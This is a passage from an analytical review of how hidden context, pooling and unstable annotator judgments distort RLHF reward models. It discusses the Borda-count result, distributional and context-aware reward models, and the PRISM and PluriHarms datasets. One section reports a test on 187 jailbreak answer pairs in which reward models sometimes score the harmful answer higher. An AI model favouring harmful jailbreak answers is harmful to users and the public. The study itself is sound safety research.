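Arzberger and colleagues concede that situations have much in common and don't want developers to handle each one individually. The shared factors they name include age, gender, ethnicity, culture and location. But they argue that demographic variety is not enough to capture people's situations. A developer who knew all of these factors still wouldn't know that the worker was stressed or that the engineer's visa depended on her job.

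A more useful test is whether a fact would change which answer is better. For the career prompt, what the user could lose by resigning passes this test, while their favourite sport almost certainly fails it. The relevant facts differ from prompt to prompt, so a standard form won't work. Arzberger and colleagues mention software that searches for the most informative questions to ask about a situation, which might help.

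A general rule can take the situation into account. "Comfort people who want comfort, and give practical steps to people who want those" is one such rule, and it handles the stress example once someone knows what the user wants. Arzberger and colleagues say that situated values rest on a normative basis. Their example is act utilitarianism, the very general rule that the right action is whichever creates the most happiness. Their argument does count against rules that leave out relevant circumstances, such as always preferring the more empathetic answer.

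They also make a stronger claim, that the concrete meaning of a value emerges in the situation and may be impossible to define beforehand. Taken strictly, this would undermine any annotation done before release, including their own proposal, since one worker's account of her stress would reveal little about what the next user needs. Their plan to involve users after release partly answers this objection. A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. It holds that rules written in advance work for familiar situations but need revising for unfamiliar ones.

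### Evidence and later attempts

*Nothing Comes Without Its World* is a perspective paper with no experiments. Arzberger and colleagues drew up a checklist of eight questions from their theory and used it to assess RLHF. They quote some figures loosely, for example saying that half of OpenAI's crowdworkers were Filipino or Bangladeshi when the survey figure was about 44% of 19 respondents. The paper gives a reason to expect that missing context matters, but doesn't estimate how often it changes a label.

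Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built on this critique in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which reviewed 94 alignment papers. They found that 79% did not define "values" and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They judged that 53% treated values as static, and that only 3% gave a "thick" account, which describes values within the lives of the people who hold them. The figure for preferences is much firmer than the last two, because reviewers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static and 53% on whether its account was thick. The sample covers papers published between 2016 and 2024, so it provides little evidence of whether anyone has since taken up the three proposals.

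The same Delft group has tried a form of situated annotation. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to rate the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for luxury skincare. The workers then highlighted passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the relevant parts of their identity, and wrote short explanations. The researchers interviewed five of them afterwards.

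The explanations contained information that a rating would have missed. One worker liked the skincare advertisement's promise of flawless skin because she was unhappy with her own, while another felt it implied she wasn't pretty enough. One worker treated her gender as relevant to the job advertisement and her ethnicity as relevant to the skincare one, which fits the claim that different factors matter in different situations. Some values still went unstated. A worker who approved of a passage about women's input didn't write that it was good because she thought this was obvious.

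The work took an average of 32 minutes at £9 an hour, or about £2.40 in wages for each text. At that rate, one such judgment for every prompt in InstructGPT's reward-model set would cost about £80,000, far less than the $500,000 Lambert gives for a smaller data contract. The emotional strain may be a bigger obstacle. Some workers recalled painful childhood experiences or felt guilty about their advantages, and others wrote as little as they could.

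The study can't show how much identity influenced the ratings because it had no comparison group, and workers had to answer questions about their ethnicity, gender and ability before they saw the texts, which may have prompted them to give explanations in those terms. The researchers didn't train a model on the results. The annotators described themselves, not the people who would use an answer, so repeating the exercise with the career prompt would still provide no information about the engineer's visa.

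## The view that missing context can be modelled

Some machine-learning researchers accept Arzberger and colleagues' point that the best answer depends on the situation, but treat this as a statistical problem. Statisticians often deal with unrecorded variables. If they know how one distorts the data, they can sometimes correct for it, or at least find out where it matters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out the basic mathematics. They assume that each annotator compares two answers, a and b, and picks the one with the higher value in her hidden context z, where u(a, z) is the value of a. If the values are equal, she picks at random. The reward model doesn't receive z, so the most it can learn is P(a over b), the share of contexts in which a beats b.

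Because z can include even the day of the week or a random lapse of attention, one theorem covers many different problems.

### Why the scores follow a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average position on voters' ballots. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating each available answer, with a comparison against itself counted as 50%. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

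The proof looks at the scores r after training has made the total penalty as small as possible. At that point, nudging any single score up or down can't reduce the penalty. For the Bradley-Terry formula, this means that every answer a must satisfy

Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(c))) = Σ P(a over c)

where both sums run over all the answers c. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it gets, which is its Borda count multiplied by the number of answers. The left side depends on a only through r(a), and it rises as r(a) rises. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

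An example from the paper's appendix, adapted here to the career prompt, shows how this can go wrong. Sixty percent of people value bold advice at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent, including everyone who likes the bold advice, value a modest plan at 3, and the others value it at 1. Everyone values a pep talk at 2.

| Answer | Average value | Beats bold advice | Beats modest plan | Beats pep talk | Borda count |
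|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold advice | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Modest plan | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| Pep talk | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

The bold advice has the highest average value and would win a majority vote against either alternative. But the reward model scores the modest plan highest, because that plan beats the pep talk so often.

An answer's score depends on which other answers are in the comparison set. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue beats red by three votes to two, but red has the higher Borda count, with seven pairwise wins to blue's six. Red wins only because green, which nobody ranks first, is on the ballot. Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*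 (2026) points out that even adding near-copies of an existing option can change the winner.

How often each answer is sampled matters too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. The first answer is worth 6 to one type and 3 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 9, and the third is worth 4 to both. The second answer has the highest average value. It also has the highest Borda count when the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but at 4% the first answer overtakes it. More data wouldn't fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

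Shirali and colleagues also show how the rule can favour an answer that no group strongly likes. Suppose a third of users badly want long summaries, a third badly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have a higher average value than medium ones, but medium has the highest Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this may be one reason chatbots' answers can feel like a safe average.

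### Majority preference and average value

The Borda count largely fails to reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. The majority slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, while the minority may need it to afford college. A slight preference and a serious need count equally in the labels, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

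Even with only two answers, training can favour the one that annotators value less on average. Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. If annotators always pick the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it about 0.41 higher, so training favours A.

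This reversal depends on annotators choosing without error. The Borda theorem holds either way, but the winner changes if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and so makes more mistakes when she cares less. The 60% group, for whom the answers differ by only 0.1, now chooses A 52.5% of the time. The 40% group, for whom they differ by 1, chooses A 26.9% of the time. Overall,

0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.269 ≈ 0.42

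so B wins 58% of the comparisons. People's mistakes carry information about how strongly they feel, and pooling preserves some of it. For A to win, annotators would have to be so precise that the 60% group chose A about five times in six despite the tiny difference.

How much average value can be lost when people do make such errors? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derived limits for the worst case. They put every value between 0 and 1 and multiply it by a number β, which sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 1, someone comparing the best possible answer with the worst picks the best 73% of the time, and at β = 5 she picks it 99% of the time. The Borda winner's average value can fall short of the best available by at most a factor of

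((β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β))²

The factor is 1.17 at β = 1, so the winner has at least 85% of the best average value. At β = 5 the factor is 6.4, and the guarantee drops to 16%.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues describe a population in which a small minority greatly values one answer and the majority slightly prefers all the others, with the groups balanced so that every comparison splits evenly. If each person labels only one comparison, no method can tell which answer the minority values. RLHF can also do much worse than the formula suggests when training penalises the language model for drifting from its starting point, as InstructGPT's training did. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average, and it keeps the loss to the unavoidable minimum. These are all worst cases,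 and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how often real preferences resemble them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a result that favours pooling. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently, the Borda count ranks answers by average value. This condition might hold for a tired annotator whose judgment is a little off on everything, but it fails for the advice to resign and the list of hobbies, because the value of the advice varies far more with the user's circumstances.

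In general, though, comparisons alone can't reveal average value. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. If people choose without error, the labels split evenly in both populations, and no algorithm can tell them apart. Shirali and colleagues reach a similar result for anonymous labels with Bradley-Terry errors. They also show that a developer can make an approximate correction by pairing each comparison with another from the same annotator. Recording who made each comparison takes little effort. OpenAI must have had this information for InstructGPT, since its researchers trained reward models on some annotators' labels and tested them on others'.

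*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites both the Borda theorem and Xiao and colleagues' finding that RLHF follows the majority when each comparison has a single label. The two results are compatible, though they seem to conflict. With one label per pair, every recorded share is 0% or 100%, so an answer that wins all its recorded comparisons also has the highest Borda count. But a reward model generalises across many similar prompts, which in effect pools labels from people in different contexts. The Borda theorem probably describes that case better.

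### Learning a range of values

If a single score hides disagreement, a reward model could estimate a range of values for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, which together describe a bell curve of its value across hidden contexts. The probability that A beats B is then

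P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Another version divides the scale into ten possible values and gives each a probability, so the curve can take other shapes. Training works as before, by adjusting the outputs to make the recorded choices more probable.

The width of the curve should remain however many labels the developer collects, because it doesn't represent uncertainty from having too little data. To summarise the width for a whole dataset, the researchers use r², the share of the total variation in value that the model can explain from the text. An r² of 1 means hidden context makes no difference.

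The first test of the method used an artificial problem where each answer is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an answer's value is the number itself. From 0.8 up, a hidden coin toss makes it worth either twice the number or nothing, which leaves its average value unchanged. An ordinary reward model's scores followed the Borda count and differed from the true averages. The distributional model correctly gave answers above 0.8 a wide spread of scores.

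The main experiment used Anthropic's public comparisons, and the hidden context was whether a label reflected helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers tested whether mixing the two kinds of label makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. They collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher.

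The distributional models were also tried with a cautious rule, which scores each answer by the value it would exceed in 99% of contexts. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while a safe refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Ranking by the mean favours the harmful answer, but the cautious rule favours the refusal, which scores 0.30 to the harmful answer's −0.83.

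| Reward model | Criterion in training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, cautious rule | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, cautious rule | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ten-value model with the cautious rule preferred the harmful answer in 25 of the 187 pairs (13.4%), compared with 47 (25.1%) for the ordinary model trained on the same data. The improvement depended on the cautious rule, since without it both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The models' r² also reflected the mixture in the data. For the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 on the combination.

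The experiment made context harder to recover than it was in the original data. Anthropic's workers had mostly written harmless requests for the helpfulness task and provocative ones for the harmlessness task, so a reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons using the opposite criterion. The results therefore show what the method can do when the prompt doesn't reveal the criterion, but they don't measure how badly hidden context affected Anthropic's data. The researchers also tested only the reward models and did not use them to train a chatbot.

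A wide curve shows that something unrecorded affected the labels, but not what it was. For the advice to resign, annotators may have imagined users in different circumstances or disagreed about whether loyalty to an employer matters, or some may have misread a confusing answer. Each cause would need a different remedy. The chatbot should ask about users' circumstances if those are the cause, and a developer should rewrite the answer if it is confusing. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with the widest curves, which may help them guess the cause.

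A narrow curve isn't proof of safety either, since annotators who all imagined the same office worker would produce one.

The cautious rule favours answers that few people dislike, which makes sense for preventing jailbreaks but not for the Pell Grant example. Information that is vital to some applicants and mildly annoying to others would probably get a wide curve, so the rule would rank it even lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't test this case, although their paper opens with it.

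### Splitting the error in two

Another approach is to put the context into the data. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a system first work out the context and then judge which answer is better in that context. The paper supports this with a bound on how far a reward model's judgment can be from the right one.

Let Δ(z) be how much better answer A is than answer B in context z, and let p(z) be the share of people sending the prompt who are in that context. Pitis and colleagues take the right overall margin to be the average across those people, Σ p(z)Δ(z). The reward model has its own estimates, p̂(z) for the shares and Δ̂(z) for the margins, so its overall margin is Σ p̂(z)Δ̂(z). Adding and subtracting Σ p(z)Δ̂(z) gives

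true margin − estimated margin = Σ p(z)[Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)] + Σ Δ̂(z)[p(z) − p̂(z)]

The size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

|error| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum measures the model's error in predicting preferences within each context. The second measures its error in identifying who is asking, which counts for more when the context strongly affects the answer.

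Suppose a prompt asks about a drug's side effects. Answer A is technical and answer B is plain. Doctors make up 20% of the people asking and find A better by 2, while laypeople make up 80% and find A worse by 1. The true average margin is

0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4

so B is better overall. Now suppose the annotators know exactly what each group needs but imagine that doctors and laypeople ask equally often. Their average margin is

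0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5

and the ranking reverses. The total error is 0.9, all of it from misjudging who is asking. The bound gives the same figure, 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3.

Misjudging the strength of preferences can cause the same reversal. If the annotators estimate the shares correctly but put laypeople's dislike of the technical answer at only 0.3, they get 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.3 = +0.16. Better information about who sends the prompt would fix the mistake about shares, but fixing this one requires annotators who understand laypeople better.

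The bound follows from simple algebra and holds for any way of dividing people into contexts, so the choice of division matters a great deal. With no contexts, everything depends on judging the bare prompt. At the other extreme, a context as specific as "the best answer is A" makes the judgment trivial but moves all the difficulty to choosing the context. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that useful divisions lie in between, where one description settles many comparisons. They suggest that developers might spend some of their annotation budget on describing contexts.

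Even with a perfect estimate of the average, the system still gives the doctors the plain answer unless it has the context when it answers. The average also reflects a choice about whose needs count and by how much, and the bound treats that choice as given.

### A dataset in which context reverses the answer

This approach works only if a reward model uses the context it receives. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built Reasonable Preference Reversal, a dataset of over 20,000 examples, each with a prompt, a context, two answers and a preference. The examples come in pairs that share a prompt and answers but have different contexts and opposite preferences, so a model without the context can do no better than guess.

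One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer about vitamins and history is better in the scenario where a student needs the essay for a nutrition class, and the answer about sales is better in the one where a student is entering a business competition. One version of the dataset has scenarios like these, and another has short criteria, such as "considers the economic impact".

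The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples from their dataset and an existing one of ordinary preferences. The table shows how often each model's preference matched the dataset's.

| Test | Original model, no context | Original model, with context | Context-trained model, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal dataset, criteria | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
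| Reversal dataset, scenarios | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, context guessed from prompt and answers | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context guessed after seeing the user's choice | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

On the reversal dataset, the small context-trained model beat GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 90.1% on criteria and 74.8% on scenarios. It also beat GPT-4 Turbo on Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built independently, so it had learned more than the quirks of its training data.

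The Chatbot Arena results matter most for real use. On this public website, people compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. The site doesn't record why they asked, so the researchers had GPT-4 write a plausible context. When GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the two answers, the added context hardly helped, and the context-trained model did slightly worse than the original. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but that context may have given away the choice. In the terms of the bound, training greatly reduced errors in judging preferences within a known context but did little to reduce errors in working out the context, which the career prompt left out.

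Context helped more when the researchers knew what it should be. They wrote descriptions for the parts of two other benchmarks, for instance noting when a set of questions tested honesty. With these descriptions, the context-trained model's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9% on one benchmark and from 83.8% to 87.1% on the other. A developer who runs a chatbot for nurses could similarly tell the reward model that the users are nurses.

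Models also sometimes ignored the context entirely. Pitis and colleagues told them to prefer the worse answer, so a model that followed the instruction should have disagreed with the original preferences nearly every time. On Chatbot Arena, the original reward model still agreed with those preferences 64.8% of the time, the context-trained model 51.8%, and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%.

The dataset's main weakness is that it is synthetic. GPT-4 Turbo generated it from prompts designed to avoid unclear cases, which also made the right choice fairly easy once the context is known. In a check of 100 examples from each version, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time on criteria and 95% on scenarios. This confirms that the labels make sense, but a score of 98.5% on such data is little evidence of performance on harder cases. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are mostly in English,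 cover single questions rather than conversations, and may not reflect what all users want. In real prompts, people often leave out the decisive fact because they don't know it is decisive. The dataset can't be used to test whether human judges change their minds when told such facts.

### Inferring context from past choices

Users rarely describe their circumstances, but many leave a record of choices. A personalised reward model uses this record to score answers differently for different people. Pitis and colleagues tested the idea with five invented user profiles. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test examples as each user would, and then tried to reconstruct the profile from a sample of the choices. With no profile, the context-trained model predicted 52.8% of the choices. It predicted 63.7% with a profile reconstructed from two choices, 76.2% with one reconstructed from 32, and 80.3% with the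 true profile.

A simpler method skips the written profile and puts the user's past comparisons directly into the reward model's input, with each answer labelled "chosen" or "rejected". Wang, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) that models trained this way may barely use those labels. They swapped the labels in the user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite taste, and kept only the cases in which the swap should have reversed the prediction. Of the predictions that had been right before the swap, 85.95% stayed the same.

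The models did make some use of the history. On a dataset with two simulated users, adding it raised one model's accuracy on its training examples from 48% to 97%, but the model scored only 53% on new examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts, such as associating certain past questions with certain preferences, which let it fit the training data without learning what the user liked. Telling the model to attend to the labels didn't reliably help. On a dataset with four simulated users, the share of predictions that changed after a swap fell from 21% to 8% when the model was given this instruction.

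Their proposed fix is to build each past choice into the model's weights. For every comparison in the history, the software makes a small change to one set of weights,

W_new = W_old + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with higher scores, and η sets the size of the change. Answers that resemble the chosen one then tend to score higher. Swapping the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which reverses the change, so the model can't overlook them as easily. With this method, 77.81% of predictions changed after a swap. One small model's accuracy on new examples rose from 53% to 75% on the two-user dataset, from 60% to 64% on the four-user dataset, and from 51% to 61% on a third dataset with 120 simulated users.

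The two models tested were very small, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and saw only four past comparisons per prediction. Larger models, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, might use the labels better. Their result also concerns past choices, whereas the context in the reversal dataset is a written description, which reward models used fairly well. Still, the result shows that a developer can't assume a reward model is using a user's past choices just because including the history improves accuracy. Swapping the labels is an easy way to check.

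The simulated users are much simpler than real ones. In the two-user dataset, one user always prefers the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the best method still made the wrong prediction a quarter of the time. Real users' priorities also change with what they are asking about. If the engineer has only ever used the chatbot to fix code, her past choices may show that she likes short answers, but they contain no information about her visa.

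## The view that many labels are not preferences

Pooling, situated annotation and the statistical methods all assume that an annotator who picks an answer prefers it, at least for the user she has in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should check this assumption before arguing about how to combine the labels. They think some labels express no preference, and others express one that lasts no longer than the task.

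Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to the career prompt, and 50 choose each. Half may firmly believe that people should make the best of their current job, and the other half that people should leave. Or perhaps none of them has a view about what strangers should do, and each picks at random. The labels look the same in both cases. A developer could personalise answers for the two groups in the first case, but would have no basis for doing so in the second.

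Asking everyone again a week later would reveal the difference. People with firm views would repeat their choice, while random choosers would repeat theirs half the time. If a share s of the labels are coin tosses and the rest never change, the share of choices that match the second time is

1 − s/2

so a match rate of 90% would mean that 20% of the labels were coin tosses. Few preference datasets include the repeats needed for this calculation.

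### Lessons from surveys and gambles

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no opinion on the question. In 1964 he compared the same people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise the study, many respondents' first answers were almost no help in predicting their later ones. People without an opinion may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change sharply when "don't know" is an option. Unstable answers don't prove that someone has no opinion, though, because a person with a steady view may read a vague question differently each time.

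OpenAI and Anthropic were right to discard near-ties if most came from people with no preference, even though a few near-ties may have contained information about the user.

Constructed preferences are real while a person is answering, but the person forms them on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between gambles and also to put a price on each. People often put a higher price on the gamble they hadn't chosen. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people form preferences when asked, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have, and that the way of asking affects the result. An annotator who has just read about layoffs might prefer the advice to stay in a job, then prefer the advice to leave after hearing from a friend who was happy to have resigned.

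Arzberger and colleagues would not consider this a defect, since they think values take shape in particular situations. The two positions are compatible as long as a consistency test keeps the situation fixed. If the nurse wants different advice after a holiday, that doesn't show she had no preference before it.

People may also read the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each annotator could give the same labels every time, so repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. Researchers would have to interview them, or check whether people from different groups who otherwise answer alike diverge on particular items. Clearer guidelines can fix a misunderstanding, but they can't resolve a disagreement about values, such as when an annotator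 reads "helpful" as "supportive" because she thinks people most need support.

### Two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant typed an opening prompt and rated up to four models' answers with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted the slider's position to a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. Participants received no guidelines on what made an answer good.

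In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated requests, not answers, so their ratings are only a rough guide to how people choose between two answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts rated by the same person, using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The researchers required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, which is more than about one standard deviation of an annotator's own shifts.

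| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Answers | Requests |
| Matched pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Average gap in those pairs | 34 points | 42 points |

In the most striking PRISM case, a participant typed "Hello", and the model greeted her and offered to help. She rated the same reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to think of a preference about greetings that would explain all three scores.

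### What the repeated PRISM ratings can show

In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these pairs as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to problems with the task, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. They judged the remaining pair to reflect a genuine but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

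The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed, and they don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so it doesn't follow that 57% of preference labels are non-attitudes. They acknowledge that the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

The classification also relied partly on what people were rating. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks did. This pattern mostly follows from the method, because Ghafouri and colleagues labelled a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about such content. They nevertheless present the pattern as evidence that their categories capture something real. Independent evidence could come from response times, or from asking participants whether they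 had an opinion.

The other answers on the screen may explain some of the inconsistency. A rater might score the same greeting lower beside a warmer reply than beside three dull ones. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, answer and model, but they don't report matching the three rival models. If PRISM drew its models at random, two screens showing the same model had a 1 in 1,140 chance of sharing the other three. A reward model usually learns from which answer wins, and the ranking stays the same if a change of rivals lowers every score on the screen by 30 points. The researchers recommend that tests of comparison data check whether the preferred answer changes, but they didn't check this in PRISM.

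Some repeats may come from a single screen, because after the opening turn both answers came from the same model, which could produce the same text twice. In one case, a participant thanked the model for its advice and gave its reply, which mentioned investing tips, scores of 100 and 50. She probably saw two copies side by side, since the same exchange is unlikely to have arisen in two conversations. She may have assumed that she was supposed to set the two sliders differently. The different scores would then reflect a flaw in the task and would not be evidence about whether her preferences change over time.

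Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a numerical scale adds noise to each person's ratings because it is harder to use than a simple ranking. Ordinary preference annotation, with written guidelines and a choice between two answers, may therefore produce more consistent labels than PRISM did.

### Why PRISM has rates of both 20% and 56%

According to an appendix to the paper, the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of her pairs, much higher than the overall rate of 20% in the main results. These figures can't describe the same pairs, because only 103 of about 388 annotators in the main results had any inconsistent pair, so the median annotator's rate there was zero.

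The 56.4% median comes from a robustness check with a much larger pool of pairs. At the same similarity threshold of 0.9, this pool contains 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, so a median close to that is unsurprising.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why the pool grew from 683 pairs to 43,933. PRISM's published totals imply an average of about 3.75 answers on each opening screen, and pairing up the answers on every screen gives roughly 42,000 pairs, so the larger pool may consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt. A 15-point gap between two such answers would mean only that the participant liked one better, which is what the task was meant to find out.

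This would also explain why the rate barely changes, staying between 54.0% and 54.9%, however closely the prompts have to match. The explanation is still a guess, and it fits less well with the fact that only 26,582 pairs have a similarity of exactly 1, although rounding may have hidden some exact matches. Unless the researchers show that the pairs compare ratings of the same answer, the 56% figure is weak evidence that people contradict themselves.

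### When two harm ratings should differ

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in three pairs were the same request in different words, while the prompts in the other four pairs differed in how harmful they were. In one of those four, the first prompt is a question about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. An annotator who gives the second a higher score is behaving as the researchers think she should.

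Yet the overall figure still counted a correct difference of 15 points as an inconsistency. Judging from the appendix, the annotator's scores differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs. Such differences are likely because of how Li and colleagues built the dataset. A language model wrote 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final set kept at most two versions of any request. Closely matched prompts may well be two versions that the model wrote to differ in harm.

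A second analysis avoids this problem by counting only differences of more than 30 points for equivalent prompts and more than 15 points in the wrong direction for the other pairs. This leaves 78 of the 673 observations, or 11.6%. The equivalent pairs provide the clearest evidence.

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Annotators who differed by more than 30 |
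|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The last two pairs have different consequences for pooling. On the security prompts, many people changed their scores, but the changes nearly cancelled out, as independent errors do when averaged. On the reactor prompts, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and collecting more ratings of that wording would only give a more precise estimate of the lower average.

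One annotator rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a clear example of a constructed preference. But the wordings aren't perfectly interchangeable. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second is about how to "maximize reactor power output", which might sound like an engineer's goal. In the security pair, only the second prompt's writer claims to be studying the subject. Annotators who aren't told the context of use have to infer it from such details, so some may have changed their scores because they pictured a different person asking. Still, a score of 0 for suppressing a reactor's automatic shutdown is hard to defend no matter who is asking.

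The researchers also surveyed 15 people using two equivalent pairs of prompts, and only two people (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart.

### Who changes the harm verdicts?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Here they measure inconsistency differently. They group prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculate

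inconsistency = variance of her scores within a theme / expected variance for random prompts

The random sets come from the same annotator's ratings and contain as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means her scores are as scattered within the theme as in a random set. The average was below 1, so most people's ratings had some structure.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that an annotator is unreliable. The prompts within one theme range from mild questions to dangerous requests, so a careful annotator's scores should be spread out.

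To test the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, treating a score of 50 as the cutoff for harm. When they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11, or 7.3%. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two results, in which case filtering out the inconsistent annotators accounts for only the 11.3%. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the researchers removed a random half of the annotators. That number could be large, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts.

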